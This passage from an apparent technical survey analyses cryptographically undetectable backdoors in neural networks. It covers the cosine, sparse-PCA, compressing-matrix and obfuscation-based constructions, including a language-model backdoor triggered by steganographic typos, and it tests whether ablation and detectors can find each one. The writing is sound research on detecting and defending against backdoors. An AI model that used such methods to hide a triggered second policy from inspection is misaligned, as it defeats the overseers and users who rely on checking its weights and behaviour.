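For inputs with 10,000 coordinates, one setting of the construction gives a key with 100 non-zero entries and length 20. These numbers are for illustration, and a secure key would probably have to be longer. Along the direction of $s$, neighbouring layers are $1/20=0.05$ apart and the cloud has a standard deviation of about 1, so about forty layers fit within one standard deviation of the centre. Anyone who projects the weights onto exactly this direction sees the layers. Projecting onto a direction three degrees away mixes in enough Gaussian noise to blur them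 completely. The mean and variance along $s$ are almost the same as along any other direction, so spectral defences, which look for directions of unusual variance, do not find it.

The evidence that nobody can find the layers efficiently comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). An observer receives many pairs $(y,z)$, in which $y$ is always a vector of $n$ independent standard normal numbers. In one case $z$ is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. In the other case there is a secret unit vector $u$, and

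$$z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is a large constant and $e$ is a little normally distributed noise. The observer has to decide which case holds. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved that if $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt{n}$ and the noise is not too small, an efficient solution would yield an efficient way to find approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, including the hardest ones. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers rests on the assumption that no such method exists.

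Goldwasser and colleagues get from CLWE to a backdoored classifier in three steps.

1. Keep only the pairs with $z$ close to ½ and throw away the $z$ values. If $z$ was random, it had nothing to do with $y$, so the remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussian ones. If there was a secret, the remaining vectors all have $\gamma\langle y,u\rangle$ close to a half-integer, so they are pancakes with key $s=\gamma u$. An algorithm that could recognise pancakes would therefore solve CLWE.
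2. Scatter the $n$ coordinates among a much larger number $d$ and fill the rest with fresh normal numbers. This step makes the key sparse. In the example above, $n=100$ and $d=10{,}000$.
3. Suppose some algorithm can detect backdoored classifiers. Take a set of vectors that are either ordinary or pancakes, use them as first-layer weights, train the output weights honestly, and give the network to the detector. Its verdict tells us where the vectors came from.

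The third step works because the honest and dishonest procedures differ only in where the vectors $g_i$ come from. The theorem holds for every data distribution. For any constant $c$, the attacker can choose a trigger that changes only $d^{1/c}$ coordinates and has length $2d^{1/(2c)}$.

A cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not protect the client, because the provider can plant the backdoor while doing exactly that. The client would also have to control the randomness, by supplying it, by making the provider prove that it came from the right distribution, or by having several servers generate it jointly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that these remedies suit a provider who only rents out computing power, and that a provider who also designs the training procedure is much harder to check.

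### Where the key acts

The ablation argument below is an inference from the construction. Let $\hat{s}$ be the unit vector along the key, and let $P$ remove this direction from the input before the first layer. Since $Ps=0$, we have $P(x+s)=Px$. A triggered input and its clean original therefore become identical, and the network computes the same thing from both. So the backdoor has a one-dimensional mediator at the input.

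On its own, this result is weak, because any backdoor whose trigger is one fixed pattern added to the input has a mediator of this kind. We can always project the pattern out. A mediator at the input is nearly as trivial as one at the output. This construction is unusual because nobody can find the mediator efficiently from the weights.

An efficient method for finding the secret direction would also be an efficient detector of the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. An observer can check a candidate direction by scaling it to the key's length, which is public, and computing its dot product with every $g_i$. If all the results are close to half-integers, the candidate is the key. In an honest network practically no vector would pass this test, because the hidden layer has many more units than the key has entries. White-box undetectability does not generally guarantee that a backdoor's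 direction is hard to find, because an algorithm might output the right direction without being able to recognise it as the backdoor's.

Ablating a direction close to the key doesn't help much either. Suppose the defender's direction is three degrees off. In the example, the key has length 20, so a remainder of length $20\sin 3^\circ\approx 1$ survives. This shifts each $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ by a random amount of about one full cycle of the cosine, so the triggered input gets an essentially random score. The attacker no longer controls the decision, but the honest answer isn't restored.

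Because of the same sensitivity, ablating $\hat{s}$ also scrambles the features of clean inputs, unless they have almost no component along it. A defender who knew the key would therefore have to refit the output weights afterwards. A defender who can do that might as well redraw the first layer with trustworthy random numbers before refitting, which removes the backdoor without requiring the key.

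### The hidden layer has no accept bit

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of all $m$ features after the cosines. The trigger turns $\Phi(x)$ into approximately $-\Phi(x)$, its reflection through the origin. This shift of about $-2\Phi(x)$ depends on the input, so no single vector describes the trigger's effect after the cosines.

The average triggered activation is minus the average clean one, so the difference of means is minus twice the clean average. Because the phases $b_i$ are random, each feature is positive on some inputs and negative on others, and its average over varied data tends to be near zero. The estimated direction is then mostly noise. If the clean activations were perfectly symmetric around the origin, triggered and clean activations would have the same distribution, and no classifier of hidden activations, linear or otherwise, could distinguish them.

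Ablation in the hidden layer cannot stop the flip unless it wipes out the score, which destroys the classifier. Whatever subspace we remove, the triggered activation is still the negative of the clean one, up to the small errors. In the example, removing the third feature gives $(0.8,-0.5,0)$ on the clean input, with score 1.3, and the triggered input scores −1.3.

This network has no counterpart to the signature backdoor's accept bit, because it never checks for a trigger. A triggered input goes through the same computation as any other, and its output is reversed because of how the first-layer weights line up with the key. The network has a linear mediator, but not in the hidden layer, so an experimenter who looked only there might wrongly conclude that none exists.

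The backdoor has a serious weakness if triggers leak. Subtracting a clean input from its triggered version gives $s$ exactly, so an observer with one pair can trigger the backdoor on any input, whereas the signature backdoor is non-replicable. The observer can also prove the backdoor exists by using $s$ to check the half-integers. Someone who has triggered inputs without their originals can still estimate $s$ from the difference of means between triggered and clean inputs. Because the trigger is a fixed shift of the input, this estimate converges to $s$ with enough examples.

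### The ReLU version

Goldwasser and colleagues regard the cosine network as one use of a general template, which is to find a distribution that has a trapdoor and is indistinguishable from a distribution of random features used in practice. Their other example uses ReLU features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$, and classifies an input by whether the average of its features exceeds a threshold learned from data.

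The trapdoor comes from a sparse version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The task is to tell whether samples are ordinary Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions or have extra variance $\theta$ along a hidden direction $\nu$ with only a few non-zero entries, which gives the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I+\theta\nu\nu^{\top})$. When the number of samples is limited and $\nu$ has well under $\sqrt{d}$ non-zero entries, researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this. They base this on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random networks of $n$ people in which each pair are friends with probability one half. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether somebody has secretly added a group of $k$ mutual friends, if $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$.

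The key holder adds a multiple of $\nu$ to the input. Because the weights vary more along $\nu$, this spreads out the values $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ more than a shift in another direction would. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the wider spread raises the average output, which for a wide layer is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of these values. For an input of length 1 perpendicular to $\nu$, with $\theta=1$, the average is about 0.40. Adding $2\nu$ raises the variance from 1 to $1+4+4=9$ and the average to about 1.20.

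In an untampered network the same step would raise the average to 0.89, because lengthening any input raises it. So the backdoor gives the key holder an advantage over outsiders, but outsiders can already push this classifier across its threshold quite easily. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise this version, which can only turn negative classifications into positive ones. The trigger raises the hidden activations on average here, so an observer with triggers could use the difference of means.

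### From random weights to trained classifiers

Both of these constructions need a layer of untrained random weights, which few deployed models have. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the sparse PCA idea to already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker downloads or trains a good classifier, changes some weights in its last few layers, and uploads the result to a public repository.

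The definition of undetectability is hard to apply to trained weights because nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights. Choudhary and colleagues instead use as their reference the original classifier with a small amount of Gaussian noise added to some of its weights. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a faint component along a secret sparse direction $s_i$ in each modified layer $i$. Telling the two models apart is then a sparse PCA problem.

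The theorem rests on three assumptions.

- Sparse PCA is hard in the relevant range of parameters.
- The original classifier is confident on nearly all inputs, meaning that its top class leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin.
- The added noise is small enough to move the scores by less than half this margin.

The last two ensure that the noisy reference makes the same decisions as the original on nearly all inputs. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must therefore accept the reference as clean, and so cannot catch the backdoored model.

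The practical value of the theorem depends largely on whether a harmless model with added noise is the right reference. A repository could refuse any model whose weights appear to contain added noise. Under the theorem, refusing a harmless noisy model counts as a false alarm, but a cautious repository might accept a few false alarms if honest developers rarely add noise. Whether it could recognise the noise among trained weights is an open practical question. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the cosine backdoor. The detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no rate, and known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out an advantage that is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

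The experiments covered three architectures and three datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 (a larger one) and 99.6% for a vision transformer. It was lower on traffic signs, at 60.8% for ResNet-18, and varied widely between seeds. Some of the success was not due to the backdoor. On house-number images, the trigger sent 75.5% of inputs to the target class in the backdoored convolutional network, but it also sent 28.6% there in the clean one.

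Three existing detectors, which all try to reconstruct a trigger, barely separated backdoored models from references, with an average advantage of 0.12. Checking the model's accuracy might have worked better in some cases. ResNet-18 averaged 94.3% accuracy on house numbers before the attack and 85.2% after it, while adding only the noise left accuracy unchanged. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably have been suspicious. In theory, this test stops working as layers get wider, so these networks seem too narrow for the theorem's guarantee to be strong. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points, so the accuracy test would be much less useful for them.

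Fine-tuning for 20 passes over 1% of the training data reduced the attack success rate of ResNet-18 on traffic signs from 60.8% to 21.9%, but the rates for the convolutional network and the transformer on CIFAR-10 stayed at 99% or more.

This construction is the most instructive one for linear mediation. Choudhary and colleagues model a triggered activation at layer $i$ as the clean activation plus a multiple of $s_i$, and they assume that clean activations have almost no component along $s_i$. If the model is accurate, ablating $s_i$ would disable the backdoor and hardly affect clean images, and adding it to clean images' activations would trigger the backdoor. They did not run these tests, so this is an inference. Anyone with a supply of triggered images should be able to find $s_i$ by taking the difference of means. Someone with only the weights cannot find it efficiently, even with the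 original classifier for comparison, because the proof treats the original weights as known. If the sparse PCA assumption and the choice of reference hold up, a backdoor can therefore pass both tests for a mediating direction inside a trained network even though no efficient search of the weights would find it.

### Observers with unlimited time

The guarantees above apply only to efficient observers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, construct backdoors that an observer with unlimited computing time can barely detect either. Their networks can be deep, but must satisfy three conditions:

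- The first layer is a matrix $A$ of independent normal numbers that compresses $n$ inputs to a much smaller number $m$, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers, which training may change freely, are bi-Lipschitz. This means that they stretch or shrink the distance between two points by at most certain fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

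The second condition excludes the ordinary ReLU, though it permits the "leaky" variant, which only shrinks negative numbers. It also excludes any later layer that compresses, such as the final layer of a classifier with ten classes. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested their backdoor on a network that produces embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together for similar images.

The backdoor key is a vector $z$ whose entries are all 1 or −1 and for which $Az$ is almost zero. For every input $x$,

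$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the network gives nearly the same output for $x+z$ as for $x$.

To see why finding such a vector is hard, suppose $A$ has a single row. We then have to put a plus or minus sign in front of each of $n$ random numbers to bring their sum as close to zero as possible. There are $2^n$ ways to choose the signs, and the best typically gives a sum of around $2^{-n}$. The best efficient method known, which Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982, reaches only about $2^{-c\log^2 n}$ for some constant $c$, which is far larger. The attacker avoids the search by choosing the signs first and then drawing numbers that fit them.

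Unlike most backdoors, this one would stay hidden even from someone with unlimited computing time. A random compressing matrix already sends a huge number of sign vectors almost to zero, so an exhaustive search would find such vectors in honest networks too. The attacker's advantage is knowing one of them.

A test can do better than chance at detecting the backdoor, because a matrix that the attacker drew to fit $z$ is slightly unusual. The theorem limits the advantage of any test, efficient or not, to about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound shrinks as the compression increases, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that comes close to it. The test adds up the squares of the entries of $A$. The sum averages $mn$ for an honest matrix and about $m$ less for a backdoored one.

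Their embedding network had a 256 by 784 first layer, for which the shortfall is about 0.4 standard deviations. This gives the test an advantage of roughly 0.16, so it would be unreliable on any single model but would soon expose a supplier who backdoored many.

Bogdanov and colleagues also measured how hard it is to find a key. In random matrices with 10 rows and 100 columns, they planted a vector $z$ for which $Az$ has length about $10^{-10}$. The best vector that three search algorithms found gave a length of 0.03. The theorem does not cover planted vectors that make $Az$ this short. An observer with unlimited time could tell the planted matrices from random ones, and Bogdanov and colleagues only conjecture that an efficient observer could not.

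### A backdoor without a hidden behaviour

Adding the vector $z$ to an input leaves the output the same, so $z$ is not a backdoor in the sense used so far. The key holder cannot choose the output or switch the model into another mode, and no input triggers a particular behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues call pairs like $x$ and $x+z$ invariance-based adversarial examples, and note that they could produce false matches or hide a change from a system that relies on the model.

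Tests for linear mediation would find nothing, because the first layer barely responds to $z$, so adding $z$ to the input or ablating it leaves the output almost unchanged. The construction therefore does not support the idea that a language model could hide a second policy from an observer with unlimited time. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer proves having trained a model by presenting $z$. Anyone can check the proof by comparing the model's outputs on $z$ and on the all-zeros input.

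### How much power the key gives

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor by comparing its owner with the best efficient outsider. In their construction, strength is the distance between the closest pair of outputs an outsider can produce, divided by the distance the key guarantees. A strength above 1 means the key gives its owner an ability outsiders lack. In their theorem, strength grows roughly like $2^{n/m}$, reduced by a factor that depends on the later layers.

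They report that the 2022 cosine backdoor has a strength below 1 by the corresponding measure for inputs that flip a decision. This means that someone without the key can efficiently produce better adversarial examples than someone using it. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

A short calculation makes this plausible, though it is an inference and not the paper's argument. When an input moves by a random step of length $r$, the correlation between a cosine feature's old and new values is $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$. For a step of length 0.5 this is about 0.007, so the new values are almost unrelated to the old ones, and the score may well change sign. An outsider who tries several such steps should soon find one that flips the decision. By comparison, the key has length at least 2, and length 20 in the example above.

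Goldwasser and colleagues argued instead that the trigger is far smaller than natural adversarial examples, whose size they give as about $\sqrt{d}$. But that figure comes from general results showing that a typical point lies within about this distance of any classifier's boundary. A particular classifier's boundary can be much closer, and this seems to be true of the cosine network.

This doesn't affect the undetectability theorem, but it changes what the theorem shows about danger. An attacker with the key can still reverse every decision by applying the same change to each input, without searching for a new one each time. But an attacker who only wants to flip some decisions gains little by planting the backdoor.

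Bogdanov and colleagues conclude more broadly from their construction that natural components of neural networks can be a source of cryptographic hardness. Cryptographers usually have to build hard problems from rigid algebraic structures, in which a small change can ruin the security. Random compressing matrices are a standard tool for reducing the dimension of data, because they approximately preserve distances, and were not designed for cryptography. Yet finding two whole-number inputs that such a matrix maps to nearly the same point is as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography.

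The claim is well supported for a frozen layer of independent Gaussian weights. It does not automatically extend to a language model, whose weights change throughout training by gradient descent. The claim is also about what is hard to find in a network, whether or not somebody hid it there. An honestly trained network with such a frozen layer contains the same near-collisions as a backdoored one, and not even its developer knows where they are.

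## Backdoors hidden by program obfuscation

Each backdoor so far has a weakness. Anyone who reads the weights can see the signature check, and one leaked trigger reveals the key of the cosine backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an attacker could modify a natural training procedure to plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, achieve both for any training procedure if honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them.

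### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it is hard to understand but still does the same thing. Cryptographers usually study obfuscators for Boolean circuits, which compute with AND, OR and NOT gates on bits. Ideally, someone who has the rewritten circuit could learn only what they could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every circuit, and proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

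The weaker goal concerns pairs of circuits. For example, take

$$A(x,y,z)=(x\wedge y)\vee(x\wedge z),\qquad B(x,y,z)=x\wedge(y\vee z).$$

Both output 1 exactly when $x$ is 1 and at least one of $y$ and $z$ is 1. $A$ has three gates and $B$ has two, but we can make them the same size by adding a gate to $B$ that does nothing, such as an AND of the output with itself. An efficient randomised algorithm $iO$ is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets two conditions:

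- The circuit $iO(C)$ gives the same output as $C$ on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscations are computationally indistinguishable.

Somebody who receives $iO(A)$ or $iO(B)$ therefore cannot efficiently tell which formula the programmer wrote.

This would be easy without the efficiency requirement. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recalls a simple method of listing all circuits of the given size that compute the same function and outputting the first in dictionary order. Obfuscating $A$ or $B$ would then produce the same circuit. A comparable efficient method is much harder to find, but in 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one under assumptions that cryptographers consider well-founded.

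The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't cover two circuits that differ on even one input. A backdoored model and its clean counterpart differ on every trigger, so iO alone does not make them indistinguishable.

### Obfuscating the honest models too

Goldwasser and colleagues thought that obfuscating a backdoored model might make the backdoor harder to remove without destroying the classifier, but that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) were too weak for white-box undetectability. They did not elaborate, but one obstacle is that the clean and backdoored models compute different functions. Another is that ordinary training never produces an obfuscated circuit, so an inspector could identify the obfuscated model as suspicious without understanding it.

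Kalavasis and colleagues deal with the second obstacle by changing the honest procedure, which they can do because undetectability is always relative to one. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", the developer trains a model by any method and then obfuscates it before release. They argue that weights can reveal a company's methods and training data, much as source code would, and that software companies already ship compiled programs for similar reasons. Because honest models are also obfuscated, an unreadable model is not evidence of a backdoor.

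Kalavasis and colleagues think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to be possible for arbitrary training, so some restriction on the training procedure is probably unavoidable. If training involved no randomness, for example, a client with the data could repeat it and compare the weights.

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Train a network $f$ whose inputs and output are numbers between 0 and 1.
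2. Convert $f$ into a Boolean circuit $C$.
3. Apply iO to the circuit.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network.

The second step keeps the first $k$ binary digits of each input and carries out the network's arithmetic with gates. For example, with $k=2$, 0.8125 (0.1101 in binary) becomes 0.75 (0.11 in binary). If the output of $f$ changes at most $L$ times as fast as its inputs, this rounding changes the output by at most $L/2^k$.

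In the fourth step, small groups of ReLU units replace the gates. An OR of two bits is their maximum, $a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and an AND is their minimum, $b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. Reading the binary digits is harder because a ReLU network is continuous, while the first digit of a number jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. The new network therefore evaluates the circuit on $2n+1$ slightly shifted copies of the input, where $n$ is the number of input coordinates, and outputs the median. For a loan form with 20 fields, this takes 41 copies. At least $n+2$ of the copies are far enough from any jump for the network to read them correctly. These are a majority, so the median stays accurate even if the network misreads the rest.

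### A check that may be impossible to pass

The attacker follows the same four steps but alters the circuit before obfuscating it. The alteration divides each input into leading digits $x_C$, which carry its meaning, and trailing digits, which someone can change without much effect. The trailing digits hold two strings, $u$ and $\sigma$. The altered circuit computes the accept bit

$$v=\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{PRG}(u)=r]\cdot\mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{pk},x_C,\sigma)$$

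and outputs $C(x_C)$ if $v=0$ and $\hat{C}(x_C)$ if $v=1$. The circuit $\hat{C}$ is whatever the attacker wants the model to do, and for a loan classifier it can simply output "approve". The second factor checks a digital signature on the leading digits, using the public key $\mathsf{pk}$.

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) stretches a random string of $\lambda$ bits, the seed, into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. The attacker picks a secret seed $s^*$ and writes $r=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ into the circuit. To make a trigger, the attacker sets $u$ to $s^*$ and $\sigma$ to a signature on $x_C$.

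With a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature, a trigger needs 640 bits, which would fill the last 32 bits of each of 20 fields. The loan form that was too short for the earlier signature backdoor could therefore hold this trigger, if the model reads its inputs precisely enough.

The circuit uses a PRG because an undetectable backdoor needs a way to draw hard cases at random, which most secret conditions don't provide. Suppose the circuit instead contained a logical formula, and the backdoor opened for anyone who supplied values making the formula true. An attacker would use a formula with a solution, and an honest developer would use one without. Telling the two kinds apart is hard in general, but Kalavasis and colleagues point out that this is only a worst-case guarantee. For any particular formula with a solution, some algorithm already has that solution written into it and could use it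 to detect the backdoor.

### Why the two versions are indistinguishable

Let $C_r$ be the altered circuit with the string $r$ written into it. The proof compares three obfuscated circuits:

1. $iO(C)$, the honest model.
2. $iO(C_r)$ with $r$ drawn uniformly at random from all strings of $2\lambda$ bits.
3. $iO(C_r)$ with $r=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$, the backdoored model.

A random $r$ almost certainly makes the check impossible to pass. There are only $2^\lambda$ seeds, so the PRG can produce at most $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings. With $\lambda=128$, the chance that any seed produces a random $r$ is at most $2^{-128}$. If none does, $v$ is 0 on every input and $C_r$ computes the same function as $C$, so by the definition of iO the first two obfuscated circuits are indistinguishable.

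The last two circuits differ only in where $r$ came from. Anyone given a string $r$ can build $C_r$ and obfuscate it, so an efficient algorithm that could tell these circuits apart could also tell the output of a PRG from random bits. Converting the circuits back into networks doesn't help the observer, because the conversion is the same efficient procedure in all three cases. So no efficient observer can distinguish the honest network from the backdoored one, even with all the weights.

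Two details of the written proof need attention. The definition of iO compares circuits of equal size, but $C_r$ is larger than $C$ because it also contains the check and $\hat{C}$. Honest developers would have to pad their circuits with useless gates to match, or the size of the network might reveal the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues don't mention this padding. The conversion theorem also assumes that the circuit's output changes little between neighbouring inputs, but the output of a backdoored circuit jumps at each trigger. The result still seems to hold, because a trigger has exactly $k$ digits in each coordinate and the shifts are at most half a unit in the last digit, so the shifted copies all round back to the trigger.

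The seed alone would act as a password that anyone could reuse after seeing one trigger. The signature prevents this and makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the earlier construction. Kalavasis and colleagues add that obfuscation is essential here because an inspector could otherwise read the secret signing key. That seems mistaken, because the circuit contains only the public key.

### The extension to language models

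A language model's inputs are discrete, so converting the model to a circuit requires no rounding. But text has no trailing digits in which to hide a seed. Kalavasis and colleagues instead assume a steganographic function, which alters a prompt to hide a string of bits in it, and a companion function that recovers the bits. They illustrate this with typos, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need 128 words that the attacker could misspell.

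The released network contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It answers as the malicious model would if the prompt hides the right seed, and as the honest model would otherwise. The theorem states that this network is white-box undetectable among honestly obfuscated language models if iO, one-way functions and a steganographic function exist.

This result is broad, since the malicious model can be any language model, but it depends heavily on the steganographic function, which Kalavasis and colleagues assume rather than construct. Their formal definition requires only that the hidden bits be recoverable. It doesn't require the altered prompt to keep its meaning or look natural, so the theorem guarantees that the backdoor is hidden in the weights but doesn't guarantee that the trigger is hidden in the text. The language-model version also drops the signature, because it isn't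 clear which part of a prompt would correspond to the leading digits. Anyone who extracts the seed from one triggered prompt can therefore use it in others. The padding would also make an honest model much larger, because the model would have to include useless gates equivalent to a whole second model.

### Is there a mediating direction?

The accept bit $v$ is an ordinary wire in the circuit that the attacker writes, as it was in the signature backdoor. Obfuscation must preserve the circuit's outputs, but the obfuscated circuit need not contain any gate whose value equals $v$. This makes the construction the strongest candidate so far for a backdoor without linear mediation. Kalavasis and colleagues do not discuss directions or ablation, so what follows is inference from their construction.

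An observer who has the weights but no triggers could find the signature backdoor's accept bit by forcing each unit to 1 in turn. For the obfuscated backdoor, white-box undetectability covers this experiment, because any algorithm that has the weights can run the network with altered activations. If backdoored networks were more likely than honest ones to approve every loan when a unit was forced to 1, the experiment would be an efficient detector, which the theorem rules out.

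White-box undetectability does not rule out a mediating direction. Suppose honest developers instead released the model unobfuscated, with an obfuscated block that always outputs 0 and a selector that approves the loan if the block outputs 1. An attacker could put the check for $v$ inside the block. The three-step proof, applied to the block alone, shows that no efficient observer can tell this block from a harmless one. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable, but the block's output is a plain accept bit and a perfect one-dimensional mediator. A defender could hold this value at 0 in every model without harming the honest ones.

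Obfuscating the whole model removes this wire, and what replaces it depends on the obfuscator. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes recent schemes that build on functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn one function of some encrypted data and nothing else. Running a circuit obfuscated this way involves encrypting the input and decrypting only the answer. The accept bit would probably never appear unencrypted, and the network's internal values would look like noise that changes with every input. A difference of means over these values might find nothing useful until the answer emerges near the output. This is only an expectation about certain schemes, though. The definition of iO doesn't require it, and nobody seems to have proved that every small subspace fails.

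The theorem does not cover observers who have triggers. Their best evidence is the triggers, because they all contain the same seed $s^*$. The trailing digits of two unrelated inputs should agree in about half of the positions, whereas triggers agree in all 128 seed positions. An observer with a few triggers could therefore recover the seed without looking at the weights.

This also gives the observer a way to disable the backdoor inside the network. The layers that read the binary digits come before the obfuscated part, and their purpose is plain. Fixing one seed digit at the wrong value in all the shifted copies almost certainly stops every trigger from working and barely affects ordinary decisions. But this isn't linear mediation in a useful sense, because the digits are practically the input, and adding a fixed vector to them doesn't create triggers, since each input needs its own signature.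 The interesting case is the obfuscated middle of the network, where it is still an open question whether a mediator exists.

### How far obfuscation is from practice

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is "far from practical" and that the honest models are contrived, because even these must contain obfuscated circuits. The second objection affects the theorem's relevance more. Faster obfuscation could make the attack practical, but the attack would be undetectable only if honest developers also obfuscated their models. A buyer could avoid this backdoor by refusing networks that contain obfuscated circuits, but would also turn away developers with legitimate secrets.

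The newest overhead estimates support the first objection. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a signature scheme that runs partly on a quantum computer and requires iO. They report that, under the best construction, the size of the obfuscated circuit grows only slightly faster than that of the original, but that the overhead is still too great for their purpose, so they implemented the scheme without obfuscation. Their programs consist mainly of a pseudorandom function and some linear algebra. By contrast, a language model with 7 billion weights performs about 7 billion multiplications per token. At roughly a thousand gates per multiplication, its circuit would have trillions of gates before obfuscation.

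In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Suegami and colleagues replace a slow step of earlier schemes, which called an encryption algorithm repeatedly for each input bit, with matrix products. They estimate that this makes the step at least $2^{118}$ times faster. But they still describe iO as far from practical, because the remaining decryption now takes nearly all the running time. Their scheme also relies on a new hardness assumption, and its proof for general circuits holds only in an idealised model. The roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, an effort to make iO practical, lists "≥64-bit obfuscation" as a goal for 2026 and is marked 10% complete. If the figure refers to input length, 64 bits is about a hundredth of what a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels would need.

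Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and present the existence of such backdoors as their main contribution. They suggest that heuristic obfuscation, which has no security proof, might give a practical version. The theorem would not apply to that version, and whether the backdoor could be detected would again depend on the particular attack and detector.

Kalavasis and colleagues also note that simple defences would defeat the backdoor as described. Adding a little noise to a classifier's input scrambles the trailing digits, and a second language model could correct the typos in a prompt before the first one processes it. Neither defence requires finding anything in the weights. They expect that an attacker who knew about a particular defence could design a trigger to survive it.

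## Can a defender recognise the trigger when it arrives?

A trigger does no harm until somebody submits it, so a bank could tolerate a backdoored loan classifier if it could spot each trigger on arrival and pass that application to a human. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this dynamic detection, and calls examining the model without any particular input static detection. The undetectability theorems of the earlier sections are about static detection. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when dynamic detection is possible, and their answer depends on how hard the model's function is to learn.

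### The defendability game

An attacker and a defender play a game with a fixed small number $\varepsilon$ and a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that take a string of $n$ bits and output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
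3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must give the opposite answer to $f$ at $x^*$, and it may disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on as many ordinary inputs as time allows, but never sees the original for comparison. The defender wins by accepting $f$ or rejecting $f^*$, and also wins the backdoored case if the attacker fails to find an $f^*$ that obeys the rules. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so only confidence above one half is meaningful.

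### Why the trigger must be random

If attackers could choose the trigger freely, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, call either one the original, and use an input on which the functions differ as the trigger. There would be no basis for saying which function had been tampered with. Drawing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, but only if the draw happens after the attacker has committed to $f$.

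Christiano and colleagues use password functions to show why the attacker must choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$. For each string $a$, let $\mathbb{1}_a$ output 1 on $a$ and 0 on everything else, and let all inputs be equally likely. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing $x^*$, they could take $f=\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$ and $f^*=\mathbb{1}_b$ for a random string $b$. These functions disagree only at $x^*$ and $b$, which the rules allow. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender then receives a password function with a random password and an unrelated random input. The two cases are identical, so even unlimited computing time can't help. The attacker has avoided detection by removing a backdoor that was already in $f$.

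The attacker has to commit to some $f=\mathbb{1}_a$ before the trigger $x^*$ is chosen. The trigger is almost certainly not $a$, so $f(x^*)=0$, and the only password function that outputs 1 at $x^*$ is $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input.

Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so a guarantee for the defender in this game does not automatically protect against them. Impossibility results still apply, because an attacker who can choose any trigger could choose one at random.

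### Defence with unlimited computing time

A class of functions shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The password functions have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but none of them outputs 1 on two points. Classifiers that split the plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3, because they can produce every labelling of the corners of a triangle but not of any four points. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

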